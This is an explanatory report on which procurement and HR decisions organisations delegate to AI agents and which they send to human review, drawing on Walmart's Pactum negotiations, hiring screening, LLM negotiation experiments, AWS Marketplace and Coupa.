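# Autonomous agents in procurement and human resources: which decisions to delegate and which a person should review

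## What agents do in purchasing and personnel work, and what forms human review takes

Procurement is buying what an organisation needs, and human resources (HR) is hiring people, paying them and dealing with their requests. Companies and governments now hand parts of both to AI agents. An agent is software built on an AI model that chooses its own steps and acts in other systems, such as by sending an offer to a supplier, placing an order or changing an employee's record. A decision is delegated when it takes effect without a person approving that particular case. The debate is about which decisions to delegate and what a person should do about the others, since almost nobody proposes delegating all or none of them.

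When an employee asks for a $400 office chair, an agent can check the budget, compare a few catalogues and place the order. If it chooses badly and the chair arrives without armrests, the company finds out within the week, because the chair is in the office. The company then sends it back and pays for its own mistake.

Suppose the same company receives 600 applications for a bookkeeping job, and software rejects 550 of them overnight. One of the rejected applicants met every requirement. She gets a form email, the company hires somebody else who does the work well enough, and no one there has any reason to look at her application again. Applicants do report such errors. According to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, Jill Hughes, a plaintiff in a lawsuit against the HR software company Workday, says that some rejections told her she lacked a job's minimum requirements when she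 met them. Workday denies the claims and says that its tools make no hiring decisions.

The same AI model could run both processes and be wrong equally often in each. But the buyer of the chair sees the error, is harmed by it and can reverse it, while the employer in the hiring case does none of these things unless someone requires it to check for errors.

### From request to payment

A purchase passes through six steps, with a decision at each. The first is the request, where someone decides whether the organisation should buy the thing at all, to what specification and from which budget. The second is the choice of supplier. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*, which covers systems in use by 2023, describes how the shipping company Maersk handles this step. The heads of business units state their minimum requirements, buyers turn those requirements into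 scores, and only suppliers that pass may compete. A lower carbon footprint raises a supplier's score because people at Maersk decided that it should. This step therefore involves a good deal of human judgement before any software starts to negotiate.

Negotiation settles the price, the payment date and the terms for ending the contract. Buyers normally negotiate only with their major suppliers, who make up about 20% of suppliers and 80% of the budget, and offer everyone else standard terms. The remaining small purchases and suppliers, known as tail spend, account for most of a firm's contracts but little of its money. Automated negotiation appeals most here because buyers never had time to negotiate these contracts. Before the software starts negotiating, the business unit and the buyer decide which trade-offs they will accept, such as a discount in return for earlier payment. The buyer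 then steps out, as MIT Sloan Management Review describes it, and the software settles on a deal within those limits.

The order commits the firm to the purchase. After delivery, the three-way match checks that the purchase order, delivery record and invoice agree. A person or system then decides whether and when to release payment. The three-way match is a useful check on an agent because it draws on documents that the agent did not write. It will expose an invoice for goods that never came, but not a bad decision that was carried out faithfully. If an agent orders 40 chairs when the office needed 4, and the supplier delivers and bills for 40, all three documents agree.

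Firms delegate different amounts of this cycle, even within negotiation alone. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) describes a progression in three stages. In the assisted stage, the software flags a contract due for renewal, drafts the new version and may write the email, but a person sends it. A semi-autonomous system can accept clauses the firm approved in advance or move a price within set limits, while people keep the critical decisions. At Maersk, for example, an expert approves the final agreement. A fully autonomous system runs the negotiation from start to finish within its limits. The chip maker Advanced Micro Devices, for example, uses a tool that marks up non-disclosure agreements by itself. Revilla and Saenz write that the company, not the software, is responsible if the tool makes a mistake.

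### From application to offer, and after

Hiring has four steps. At the application stage, the employer decides what the job requires and where to advertise it. During screening, it scores, ranks or rejects applicants to decide whom to interview. For the interview, it decides what to ask and how to rate the answers. At the offer stage, it decides whom to hire and at what pay.

Most rejections happen before the offer stage, though public attention tends to go to the offer. In the bookkeeping example, 550 of the 599 unsuccessful applicants, more than nine in ten, are rejected at screening. Those rejected later have at least met someone who could notice an error in the software's assessment of them.

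A third kind of work is handling employees' requests, often called self-service. An employee asks how much leave she has left, books a week of it, requests a letter for her landlord or changes the bank account that receives her salary. The system must establish who is asking, find the rule that applies, decide whether she is entitled to what she wants and then change the record. Errors in the same chat window can range from a nuisance, such as a wrong answer about the office dress code, to a serious loss, such as a salary paid into a stranger's account. The employee usually notices an error, though, and unlike a job applicant, she has a manager and colleagues to complain to.

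### Agents, scoring tools and chatbots

A chatbot in the ordinary sense answers questions without changing any other system. A scoring tool takes in a record, such as a job application, and returns a number or a rank. An agent also takes actions. The distinctions are not sharp, and the companies that supply these systems do not all define them the same way. The consulting firm BCG (2026) distinguishes an "agentic workflow", in which a language model works through a fixed sequence of steps, from an autonomous agent, which plans the steps itself. MIT Sloan Management Review uses the word "chatbot" loosely, applying it to Maersk's negotiating systems, which do far more than answer questions.

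Whether a decision is delegated depends on how an organization uses the software, not on the type of software. For example, a scoring tool might rate job applicants from 0 to 100. If a recruiter reads every application and glances at the score, the recruiter decides. If the employer sets its system to reject everyone under 60, no one looks at those applicants, and their rejection is a delegated decision, even though the tool only produced a number. An agent that prepares an entire contract and then waits for a signature has not made the final decision. Workday's statement that its customers keep full control of hiring is compatible with both uses of the score.

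CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports a survey by Resume Genius, a company in the job-application business. Six percent of hiring managers said that AI can advance or reject candidates with limited human review, and 19% said that AI screens out some candidates by rules that people set. Managers in the larger group could fairly say that a human made the rules, but no human considered the individual applicants those rules removed.

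### How widely organisations use them

Estimates of adoption depend heavily on who is counting and how they define an agent. Probably the most useful recent figures come from *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), which reports a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey of 1,719 people in organisations of all sizes in May and June 2026. The survey covered systems that plan and carry out several steps of a workflow by themselves, which is close to the definition of "agent" given above. Among organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% said they were scaling such agents somewhere in the business, meaning they had gone beyond a pilot, compared with 22% of smaller organisations.

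The shares for any single function are much lower. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that 7% of respondents to the same survey said they were scaling agents in human resources and 5% in supply chain or inventory management, the nearest category to purchasing. Respondents were describing their own employers, and McKinsey sells advice on AI, but figures this low do little to promote that business.

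Simpler AI is more common in HR. SHRM, the American association of HR professionals, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. It found that 39% of HR functions used some kind of AI and 27% used it in recruiting. (The report's text gives 1,908 respondents, but its method note gives 1,722.) Most of that use is routine, such as extracting data from résumés, scheduling interviews and placing job advertisements.

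Estimates of how widely AI is used in purchasing vary greatly. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported that 73% of procurement leaders had begun deploying AI agents. That figure comes from ORO Labs, which sells procurement software, and is based on a survey of some 200 executives at companies with revenue above $500 million. *AI Rising 2026* (2026), a later survey of procurement leaders that ORO Labs sponsored, found only 22% of organisations "actively deploying" AI of any sort. The samples differ, and "begun deploying" can cover a single trial, so the 73% is a poor measure of how many purchases agents decide. The broadest count is consistent with McKinsey's. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used a US Census Bureau survey that about 117,000 businesses answered, roughly one in ten of those asked. About 18% of firms used AI at all, and sourcing was among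 the functions where those firms were least likely to use it.

### Four forms of human review

"A human in the loop" can mean several quite different arrangements. They differ mainly in when the person looks and at how many cases.

| Form of review | When a person looks | Example | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Before anything takes effect, in every case | A buyer signs each order that the agent has prepared | Every case waits, and the reviewer's attention fades |
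| Exception review | Only in cases that a rule, a limit or the agent itself sends to a person | Orders above $5,000, or from a new supplier | A mistake that looks ordinary never reaches anyone |
| Sampling audit | Later, at a random share of decisions or at totals by group | A recruiter rereads 200 rejected applications each month | The decisions have already taken effect |
| Appeal | After the decision, when the person it affected asks | A rejected applicant asks a recruiter to read her application | It helps only those who know that something went wrong |

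A firm can combine these forms of review, and usually should. An agent might place small orders without approval and send large ones to a buyer, while an auditor checks a few of the small ones each month. Exception review may be unreliable when the agent alone decides what counts as an exception, because it will not flag mistakes it is confident about. A fixed limit on the order amount triggers review however confident the agent is.

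Sampling is better than the other forms of review for estimating how often the agent is wrong. If an auditor rereads 200 randomly chosen rejections and judges 6 of them mistaken, the best estimate of the error rate is 3%, though with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 6%. Appeals give no such estimate, because a low number may mean that the decisions were good or that few people knew they could object.

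### When prior approval is worth its cost

Prior approval is the form that people most often demand, and it is also the one that costs something on every case. A simple test shows when the cost is worth paying. Let p be the chance that the agent is wrong in a given case, d the chance that the reviewer catches the mistake, L the loss that catching it avoids, and c the cost of reviewing one case, delay included. Without review the firm expects to lose p × L per case. With review it expects to lose p × (1 − d) × L, since some mistakes get past the reviewer, and it pays c every time. Review therefore pays when

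p × d × L > c.

Suppose the agent is wrong in 3% of cases, the reviewer catches 60% of its mistakes, and each mistake loses the full purchase price. If reviewing the $400 chair order costs $15, the expected saving is 0.03 × 0.60 × $400 = $7.20, less than the cost of the review. Even a reviewer who caught every mistake would save only $12 on average. Reviewing a $50,000 contract might cost $150, but the expected saving at the same error rates is $900, so the review is worth doing.

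Solving the formula for the possible loss gives a limit for exception review. With these error rates, a $15 check pays once the possible loss exceeds about $833, and a $150 check once it exceeds about $8,333. Real firms will not know p and d this precisely, but a firm without even a rough estimate of either has no basis for its approval limit.

The test leaves out some important factors, including that reviewers also overturn correct decisions. In 1,000 decisions with the same 3% error rate, 30 are wrong, and the reviewer catches 18 of them. If she also overturns 2% of the 970 correct ones, she adds about 19 new mistakes. Whether her review helps then depends on which mistakes do more harm. This matters more as the agent becomes more accurate, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions to wrongly overturn.

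A reviewer's catch rate d can vary. It is likely to fall when she has hundreds of cases to clear in a morning, and it falls with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when one's own judgement or evidence should lead one to reject it. A firm that assumes a catch rate of 60% when the real rate is 10% will let through more than twice as many errors as it expects.

The formula counts only the deciding firm's loss, L, but someone else may bear the loss. This omission separates hiring from purchasing more than any other. In the example of the qualified bookkeeper, if the company finds a nearly equal candidate among the 50 who remain, rejecting her might cost it $500. A $15 review of the rejection would save the company an expected $9, so it should not pay for one if it counts only its own loss. If the rejection also costs her $20,000 in wages, again an illustrative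 figure, counting both losses raises the expected saving to $369, well above the cost of the review. Both calculations are correct, but the first leaves out her loss. A right of appeal or a legal claim can shift part of that loss onto the company and so change what it finds worth reviewing.

The company may not see the loss, because it learns how the people it hired turned out but nothing about those it turned away. It therefore cannot estimate p for rejections from its own results, as it can for late deliveries or wrong invoices, and has to find it by sampling or counting.

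### Counting by group: the impact ratio

Some errors are visible only across many decisions. A recruiter who checks rejections one at a time may find each of them defensible and still miss that the software rejects one group far more often than another. Someone has to compare rejection rates across groups to detect the difference.

The usual measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. Suppose that 1,000 applicants from each of two groups go through the same screening, and that 300 from the first group and 210 from the second advance. The rates are 30% and 21%, so the impact ratio is 0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 0.70. In the United States, a ratio under 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. To reach 0.8, 240 people from the second group would have had to advance, 30 more than did. The ratio is relevant to what American law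 calls disparate impact, an unlawful disadvantage to a protected group that results from a neutral-looking practice and doesn't require proof that anyone intended it.

A low ratio is only a warning sign, because the groups may differ in a qualification that the job requires. Someone then has to examine whether the job really requires it. The ratio is also unreliable when the groups are small. If 3 of 10 applicants advance in one group and 2 of 10 in the other, the ratio is 0.67, which looks worse than 0.70, but advancing one more applicant from the second group would bring it to 1. With 1,000 applicants in each group, chance alone would almost never produce a gap of nine percentage points. A ratio near 1 does not show that the screening is good, since software that rejected qualified people at random would treat every group alike.

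## Negotiating with small suppliers: Walmart's system and tests of language-model negotiators

Walmart buys some of the equipment and services it uses itself, such as shopping carts and fleet services, from small suppliers in its tail spend. Its buyers had no time to negotiate with these suppliers, so they offered standard terms. Negotiating a small contract rarely saves enough to justify the effort. Genuine Cable Group, an American firm that planned to use the same kind of software as Walmart, has supplier deals worth as little as $10,000 a year, according to MIT Sloan Management Review. A 1.5% discount on a deal that size would save $150, probably less than the cost of the buyer's time.

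Walmart gave these negotiations to software from Pactum, a company that Martin Rand co-founded. Kahn (2021), in *This A.I. startup is saving Walmart and other big companies millions*, reports Rand's estimate that the average Fortune 500 company has $240 million tied up in inefficient deals with small suppliers. Rand has a commercial interest in that figure, but the problem is real, because if nobody negotiates a contract, neither side finds out whether a different one would suit both better.

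### What the buyer sets and what the software settles

People make the first decisions. Pactum's negotiation experts ask the buyer what price, delivery, payment date and quality guarantees it wants, which of these it would trade for others, and which limits the software must never cross. The buyer also chooses the suppliers and provides the data on them. Remko van Hoek, who studied the system at Walmart, calls this "controlled AI" in *Cultivating Innovation at the Intersection of Academia and Industry*, a podcast from Walton College, the business school where he teaches. He means that the software does not decide whom to approach or what to negotiate about.

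Suppose a firm repairs carts for Walmart for $100,000 a year and is paid 30 days after each invoice. (These figures are invented.) Walmart would like to pay after 60 days but will accept 45. In return, the software is allowed to offer the firm a chance to sell Walmart more services, or 60 days' written notice before Walmart ends the contract. The standard terms let Walmart end it at any time. The software is not allowed to raise the price.

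The software writes to the firm's owner and sets out a few combinations. Her choices show what she cares about. If she prefers quick payment to the prospect of more business, for example, she is probably short of cash. The software then looks for the combination that is worth most to Walmart and still satisfactory to her. She can make a counteroffer, or leave the chat and return the next day.

If she agrees to 45 days and the notice period, the deal falls within the limits and closes without anyone at Walmart approving it. If she insists on a higher price, her request goes to a person, which makes this exception review with a fixed limit. Pactum's *Capture savings your team could never reach* describes the same rule for discounts. Software that has asked for 2% accepts 1.5% if the buyer's range allows it, and anything outside the range goes to the buyer's staff. Revilla and Saenz add that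 Walmart also lets AI settle replenishment terms without human approval for low-margin items it buys often.

In 2023 MIT Sloan Management Review described tools of this kind as deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same result. The software could therefore not make a concession that nobody had authorised, but it could still repeat a mistake in the limits. Pactum's system can run 2,000 negotiations at once. If each contract is worth $50,000, a limit that is one percentage point too generous costs the buyer up to $1 million. Exception review would not catch this, because every deal is within the limits. A buyer could catch it by running a small batch first and reading those contracts before releasing the rest.

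### The Canadian pilot and the later expansion

Walmart Canada tried the system for three months with 89 suppliers, five buyers and staff from finance, treasury and legal. The software reached agreement with 64% of suppliers, against a target of 20%, in an average of 11 days. Walmart saved 1.5% on the spending it negotiated and extended its payment terms to an average of 35 days. These results come from a 2022 Harvard Business Review article by Van Hoek, Mary Lacity and two Walmart executives, Michael DeWitt and Travis Johnson. Talking Logistics' *Negotiating With A Chatbot* (2023) and the Association for Supply Chain Management's *AI Powers Procurement at Walmart* repeat the main figures.

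The two accounts define the 64% differently. Talking Logistics gives it as a share of the 100 suppliers Walmart invited, which would mean 64 deals. ASCM gives it as a share of the suppliers that took part, which would mean 57 deals if all 89 count as participants. Either way, the result is about three times the target. The 35 days is the length of the new payment term, not the number of days added. Neither account gives the old term, so the size of Walmart's gain is unclear.

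Walmart then extended the system to the United States, Chile and South Africa. ASCM reports that it reached deals there with 68% of participating suppliers and saved 3% on average. After Walmart added mid-sized suppliers, MIT Sloan Management Review put average savings at 7% to 10%. Rand had claimed in 2021 that profitability gains were 2.8% to 6.8% per deal. These percentages cover different purchases and perhaps different definitions of a saving, so they do not show that the software improved from 1.5% to 10%. In July 2026, Procurement Magazine (2026) described Walmart as still using Pactum at scale for payment terms and price discounts.

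None of these figures is fully independent. Two of the pilot study's four authors worked for Walmart. Van Hoek says on the podcast that he teaches Walmart's executives and helps other companies explore how they could use Pactum. He and Lacity also wrote the article in MIT Sloan Management Review. Lacity says on the podcast that "we study early adopters who are successful", an approach better suited to learning how a technology can work than how often it does. These ties are no reason to think the figures are false, but nobody without a stake in the programme seems to have checked them.

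The pilot also appears to have had no comparison group, based on the two accounts. Some suppliers might have accepted the same terms from an ordinary email listing three options. To measure the software's contribution, Walmart would have had to randomly assign some suppliers to receive such an email and others to negotiate with the software.

The gain from each negotiation appears to be small. Pactum reports more than 50,000 supplier negotiations and more than $21 million in discounts from this type of campaign, or roughly $420 per negotiation. That excludes the value of later payment, which may be larger. Small gains suit automation, since few firms would have a buyer negotiate for $420, but they also make fees important. In 2021 one of Pactum's price plans charged an annual licence plus $600 to $6,500 for each successful negotiation. At a saving of 1.5%, a contract must be worth $40,000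 a year to cover even the $600 fee in its first year.

### What surveys of suppliers can show

Most published evidence on how suppliers fared consists of satisfaction surveys. In Walmart's follow-up surveys, according to MIT Sloan Management Review, 67% of suppliers found the system easy to use and 83% liked being able to make a counteroffer. Three other sources report the share of suppliers who prefer the software to a human negotiator: about 75% in Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*, which relays a Bloomberg report; 80% in a June 2026 issue of Procurement Magazine, which adds that these suppliers thought the outcome fair; and 82% on Pactum's website. None gives the number of respondents or the wording of the question.

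The surveys are decent evidence that the chat is easy to use. The preference figures are harder to interpret because many suppliers had never negotiated with a human buyer at Walmart. They may have been comparing the software with a form letter or with their idea of a Walmart buyer. The suppliers also depend on Walmart for business, and those that ignored the invitation may never have received the survey.

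Even an honest and complete survey would leave out what the supplier most needs to know, which is the terms Walmart would have accepted. Suppose the owner of the repair firm agreed to wait 60 days for payment and was pleased to get the notice period in return, but Walmart would have accepted 45 days. The extra 15 days tie up about $4,110 of her cash, which costs her about $490 a year if she borrows at 12%. She could still give the system top marks because she doesn't know Walmart would have agreed to pay sooner.

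### Nine language models bargain over a supply contract

Researchers can measure such losses in experiments, where they know what each deal is worth to both sides. The most detailed test so far, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), covers large language models (LLMs), the text-generating AI models behind many newer agents. These models compose their own offers and can respond differently to the same message, so the results are weak evidence about the deterministic tools that MIT Sloan Management Review described. However, Liang and Xu refer to Pactum's current products as LLM agents.

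Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiated with one another 9,840 times. In the standard version of the negotiation, a seller makes a product for $30 a unit and a buyer resells it for $60. They must agree on a quantity and a total payment. The buyer knows whether demand will be high (80 units on average) or low (40 on average), but not exactly how many units customers will want. The seller knows only that high and low demand are equally likely. Unsold units are worth nothing. The two sides take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and if they fail to agree, both get nothing.

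The problem is hard because only the buyer knows its own demand. A buyer with high demand has a reason to pretend that its demand is low, since the seller could ask for more if it knew the truth. A buyer with low demand therefore has to make an offer that a high-demand buyer would not want to imitate.

Liang and Xu compared the models with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a standard solution from game theory in which each side's strategy is the best response to the other's and the seller uses the rules of probability to update its beliefs about the buyer's demand after each offer. If the buyer makes the first offer, that offer reveals its demand and the seller accepts at once. If the seller goes first, a buyer with high demand accepts in round one, while a buyer with low demand makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts in round two. The average across all cases is 1.25 rounds.

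In the 2,160 negotiations in which each model faced a copy of itself, the models reached a deal 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the profit available to the two sides together. They took 2.98 rounds on average, partly because of sellers' opening offers. Sellers who went first proposed an average of 60.5 units, close to the midpoint between 40 and 80. That quantity is wrong for either kind of buyer, so the two sides had to haggle towards a better one.

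How much the delay matters depends on the setting. In the experiment, each further round reduced the value of a deal. At a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a profit agreed in round three is worth 81% (0.9 × 0.9) of the same profit in round one. By this measure, delay cost the sides between 21% and 34% of the available profit. But a round between two models takes seconds, and Liang and Xu treat the figure as a stress test. The loss would be real at a firm where a person had to approve every offer.

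### A contract that loses money, and the check that stops it

The models also accepted some deals with a negative expected profit, which their instructions told them to reject. Among the older and weaker "baseline" models, 19.2% of negotiations ended in a deal that lost money for one side. The rate was 0.6% for mid-tier models and 0.0% for the providers' flagships, though when flagships from different providers faced each other, 3 of 1,440 deals lost money for one side. Two baseline models accounted for most of these deals, GPT-4o-mini with a rate of 36.2% and Qwen2.5-14B with 20.0%. Neither is a reasoning model, the kind that works through a problem before it answers. The third baseline model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, is a reasoning model, and its rate was 2.9%.

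With the study's prices, such a contract can start with the seller offering 60 units at $45 each, or $2,700 in total. This looks like an even split of the $30 margin. The seller's profit would be $2,700 − 60 × $30 = $900. A careless buyer calculates that it will sell the 60 units at $60 each for $3,600, and also make $900.

But this buyer has low demand. Customers will want 40 units on average, give or take about 10, so if it stocks 60 it can expect to sell only 39.9 of them. Its expected revenue is then about $2,395, and its expected profit is $2,395 − $2,700 = −$305. The buyer's mistake was accepting too many units, since the price per unit was reasonable and the seller did nothing dishonest.

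An automatic profit check would stop this deal. It is an ordinary program, separate from the language model, that runs after the model accepts and before the contract takes effect. For the buyer it tests whether

resale price × expected sales − payment ≥ 0,

and for the seller whether

payment − unit cost × quantity ≥ 0.

In this case the buyer's result is −$305, so the program blocks the contract or sends it to a person. The same check would pass a contract for 40 units at a total of $1,800, because the buyer would expect to sell about 36 of them and earn $361. The seller would earn $600. Unlike prior approval by a person, the check costs almost nothing per case and isn't affected by fatigue. The three-way match would miss the problem, because all three documents would show 60 units.

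In 109 of the 138 loss-making deals, the buyer paid more than its expected revenue, and in the other 29 the seller accepted less than its costs. This is consistent with the difference between their tasks, since a seller only has to multiply, while a buyer has to reason about uncertain demand.

The check relies on a demand forecast, so a bad forecast can let a bad contract through. It also ignores how the two sides divide the profit. A contract for 40 units at $2,150 would pass, though the buyer would make about $11 and the seller $950. Liang and Xu recommend checking both sides' profits, which they could do because they knew both sides' numbers. A real buyer rarely knows its supplier's costs, so the supplier needs its own check, and the owner of a small repair firm may not have one.

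The 19.2% is also not an estimate of how often deployed systems fail, because Liang and Xu left out the approval rules, cost databases, escalation procedures and human sign-off that surround real purchasing systems. They wanted to see what the models do on instructions alone. Their results suggest that instructions alone are not enough for a weak model. Even with a strong model, a profit check takes so little effort that it's hard to see why a firm would do without it.

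### Who gets the profit

When both sides ran on the same model, the buyer's share of the profit averaged 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. Among the Qwen models, it ranged from 53% for the baseline model to 91% for the flagship. Nobody told the models to favour buyers or sellers, and the study doesn't establish why the providers differ.

These shares don't hold in negotiations between different models. Google's flagship, Gemini-3-Pro, took 67% of the profit as a buyer against the other two flagships and kept 48% as a seller. Qwen's flagship kept only 27% as a seller. To know how its agent will fare, a company therefore has to test it against the models its suppliers use, and it may not know which models those are.

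Patience, set by the discount factor in each agent's instructions, accounted for 90% of the variation in the buyer's share that the experiment could explain. A firm can choose this factor when it sets up its agent, and it need not reflect how much delay actually harms the firm. The best choice for buyers varied by model. Each agent in the study knew the other's discount factor, but companies in a real negotiation normally wouldn't have that information.

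The wording of an agent's instructions can also affect the result. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents then held about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a lease and a job offer. All of them ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the differences came from the instructions. Agents with warm, friendly instructions reached agreement more often and left their counterparts with a better impression. When they reached a deal, however, they claimed less of the value, while dominant agents claimed more.

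A high agreement rate in the Walmart figures is therefore weak evidence of good terms. This is even clearer in *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), which has 18 models buy from suppliers over a simulated year of business. Only 73 of 12,060 negotiations with honest suppliers ended without a deal, so the agreement rate hardly distinguished one model from another. Yet no model got prices down to the supplier's cost floor. The models scored between 0.60 and 0.81 on a scale where accepting the first quote scores 0.50. The supplier satisfaction Walmart reports also partly reflects how the negotiation was conducted, which the buyer's side controls. In the competition, though, the friendlier agents also left more for the other side when they made a deal.

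### Project Deal: better agents, and people who did not notice

In *Project Deal* (2026), the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude trade real belongings on behalf of 69 employees. In December 2025 Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and at what prices. Each employee had $100 to spend. Claude agents then posted items and haggled with each other on the office messaging system, and nobody could intervene or approve a deal. In the version that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods. One agent bought an employee the same snowboard he already owned.

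Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. Because the models were assigned at random, differences between the Opus and Haiku groups are good evidence of the model's effect.

People whose agent was Opus completed about two more deals on average than people whose agent was Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so each gap was roughly an eighth of that. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was, with the same human buyer and seller both times.

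Participants hardly noticed the difference between deals made by Opus and those made by Haiku. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. They then ranked the results of all four runs without knowing which model had represented them. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results.

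The 17 to 11 split is weak evidence because, with only 28 people, it is compatible with no preference at all and also with a true preference for Opus of 70% or more. The nearly identical fairness ratings are better evidence that people missed the difference. The participants were volunteers from a single company, which sells both models, and they traded with colleagues for small sums. Anthropic calls the experiment a pilot and says it does not reflect how agents should be deployed in the real world.

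The result still fits the other experiments in one respect, because Liang and Xu also found that the stronger of two OpenAI models took more of the profit, whether it was buying or selling. Between rival providers' models, though, they found that capability alone did not determine which one took more. The evidence on instructions is mixed. People in Project Deal who told their agents to bargain hard did no better once Anthropic accounted for their higher asking prices, but dominant instructions did help in the much larger competition by Vaccaro and colleagues.

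### Is this fair to the supplier?

Defenders of automated negotiation point out that small suppliers previously had to take or leave a standard contract. Van Hoek argues that they can now discuss terms, take their time and make choices that Walmart did not offer them before. He adds that Walmart does not reopen a deal once it is made. According to Kahn, some suppliers told Pactum that they felt more "heard" by the software than they ever had by Walmart. Software also can't accept dinners or rounds of golf, which should help suppliers that can't afford to offer them.

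The trades can also make both sides better off than a standard contract would. Suppose the repair firm borrows at 12% and Walmart at 5%. If Walmart pays 15 days sooner, the firm saves about $490 a year in interest and Walmart loses about $205. A discount of $350 would leave each of them roughly $140 better off.

If Walmart instead pays 15 days later and gives nothing in return, it gains $205 and the repair firm loses $490, so together they are worse off. Pactum advertises longer payment terms as a way to free up the buyer's cash, and reports a median extension of 30 days among suppliers that agreed to longer terms. A 30-day extension would cost the repair firm nearly $1,000 a year, about 1% of its sales. Whether that is fair depends on what the firm gets in exchange and how freely it could have refused.

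The defence depends heavily on suppliers' freedom to decline. A supplier that can decline and keep its old contract should not end up worse off in its own judgment. But a firm that sells much of its output to Walmart may not feel able to decline, and Pactum's software lets a buyer relaunch a campaign with one click to suppliers that declined. ASCM is concerned that less flexible terms may be unfair to suppliers, and notes that Walmart had recently warned its suppliers that it would resist price increases.

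The buyer also learns more from these negotiations than the supplier does. A campaign produces records of hundreds or thousands of them. Jacob Gorm Larsen, who led digital procurement at Maersk, told Kahn that by making people choose between alternatives, the software builds a better picture of what both sides value. The buyer keeps that information, while the supplier sees only her own negotiation and can't tell whether a similar firm got better terms last week. If she buys her own agent, it may well be a cheaper model than her customer's, and Project Deal suggests that she might not notice if she gets worse terms as a result.

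This loss is smaller than a rejected job applicant's, and the supplier can refuse it more easily, because she knows she is negotiating and nothing binds her until she agrees. But she is unlikely to appeal against a loss she can't see, and the buyer has as little reason to look for it as an employer has to look for the applicant's.

A buyer could find this out with little effort. It already has every offer and counteroffer on record, so it could compare the terms of small and large suppliers that do similar work, then look into any gap that their prices or service do not explain. It could also tell each supplier, after signing, the range of terms comparable firms had agreed to. The buyer would lose some of its advantage in the next round by sharing this, which is probably the main obstacle.

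## Buying and paying within a budget: AWS Marketplace and Coupa

Walmart's buyers choose the suppliers before the software starts to negotiate. On AWS Marketplace, the online business software store run by Amazon's cloud-computing arm, an agent can now choose the supplier and complete the purchase. *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026) describes the tools Amazon announced in November 2026. A company gives its agent a budget for certain kinds of product and sets rules for which purchases go to a person. The agent can buy alone within those limits. In May, AWS had already opened an interface that let customers' own programs accept offers and manage the resulting agreements (AWS, 2026).

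Matt Yanchyshyn, the vice president in charge of Marketplace, gave Shao the example of an agent that is building a company website and needs a sign-in service. The product manager who asked for the website may not know which service to choose. Yanchyshyn thinks the agent should pick one, start a free trial and perhaps pay for a month, so that the manager soon has a working prototype. He argues that "the most important thing right now in this climate is speed," because AI tools can change from one week to the next and customers can't wait three months for the latest one.

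### When speed is a good reason to skip approval

Yanchyshyn's example fits the earlier test for prior approval, because delay adds to the cost of a review. If four developers who cost $400 a day each sit idle for three days while someone approves a $100 subscription, the review costs $4,800. The developers would probably find other work, but even a tenth of that cost would exceed the subscription's price. The possible loss is also small because the company can cancel after a month.

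A purchase can cause a loss much larger than its price, though. A sign-in service holds the login details of everyone who uses the website, and a free trial can expose them as easily as a paid subscription. A company could let the agent build its prototype with invented users, then require a security review before any real customer signs in, whatever the service costs.

Security reviews also cause much of the delay. Shao cites a June 2026 survey by G2, a software review platform, in which 39% of business software buyers named them as the biggest source of delay after choosing a supplier. Letting an agent buy without approval doesn't shorten these reviews. Adam Markowitz, co-founder of the compliance company Drata, says a review can cover 50 to 60 requirements and that an agent can cut weeks of correspondence to minutes. The agent quotes the passage in the supplier's documents that supports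 each conclusion. A reviewer can check those quotations quickly but has to read the documents to find anything the agent left out.

Amazon charges sellers fees on Marketplace sales and Drata sells the faster reviews, so both gain if customers accept the argument. Yanchyshyn says customers can send everything to a person, and that the buyer is responsible for setting the limits. In an earlier interview with George, *AWS Marketplace VP Matt Yanchyshyn On AI-Driven Procurement And Agent Mode*, he expected companies to keep their established sales processes for complex purchases.

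Bill Fitzgerald of Vanta, another compliance company, expects agents to take over more small, frequent purchases. For deals of seven figures and above, he told Shao, "you're always going to have a human in the loop." Few people would disagree, but most of the difficult decisions involve purchases under $1 million, and a review can save more than it costs on purchases far smaller than that.

### Coupa's agent prepares payments but cannot release them

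Coupa, which sells software for managing company spending, has a payment agent that selects invoices and groups them into batches, which clerks used to do by hand. Coupa (2026) announced in August that the agent had run 14 batches in its first five weeks, with 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million. In a second release eleven days later, Coupa (2026) attributed the same totals to one customer, Depot Connect International, which had adapted the agent for its own use. The figures seem to describe only that firm, although more than 450 customers use Coupa agents of some kind.

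According to PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say*, the agent cannot release the money until a person or a separate system approves the release. If a separate system approves it by applying fixed rules, the decision to pay is still delegated.

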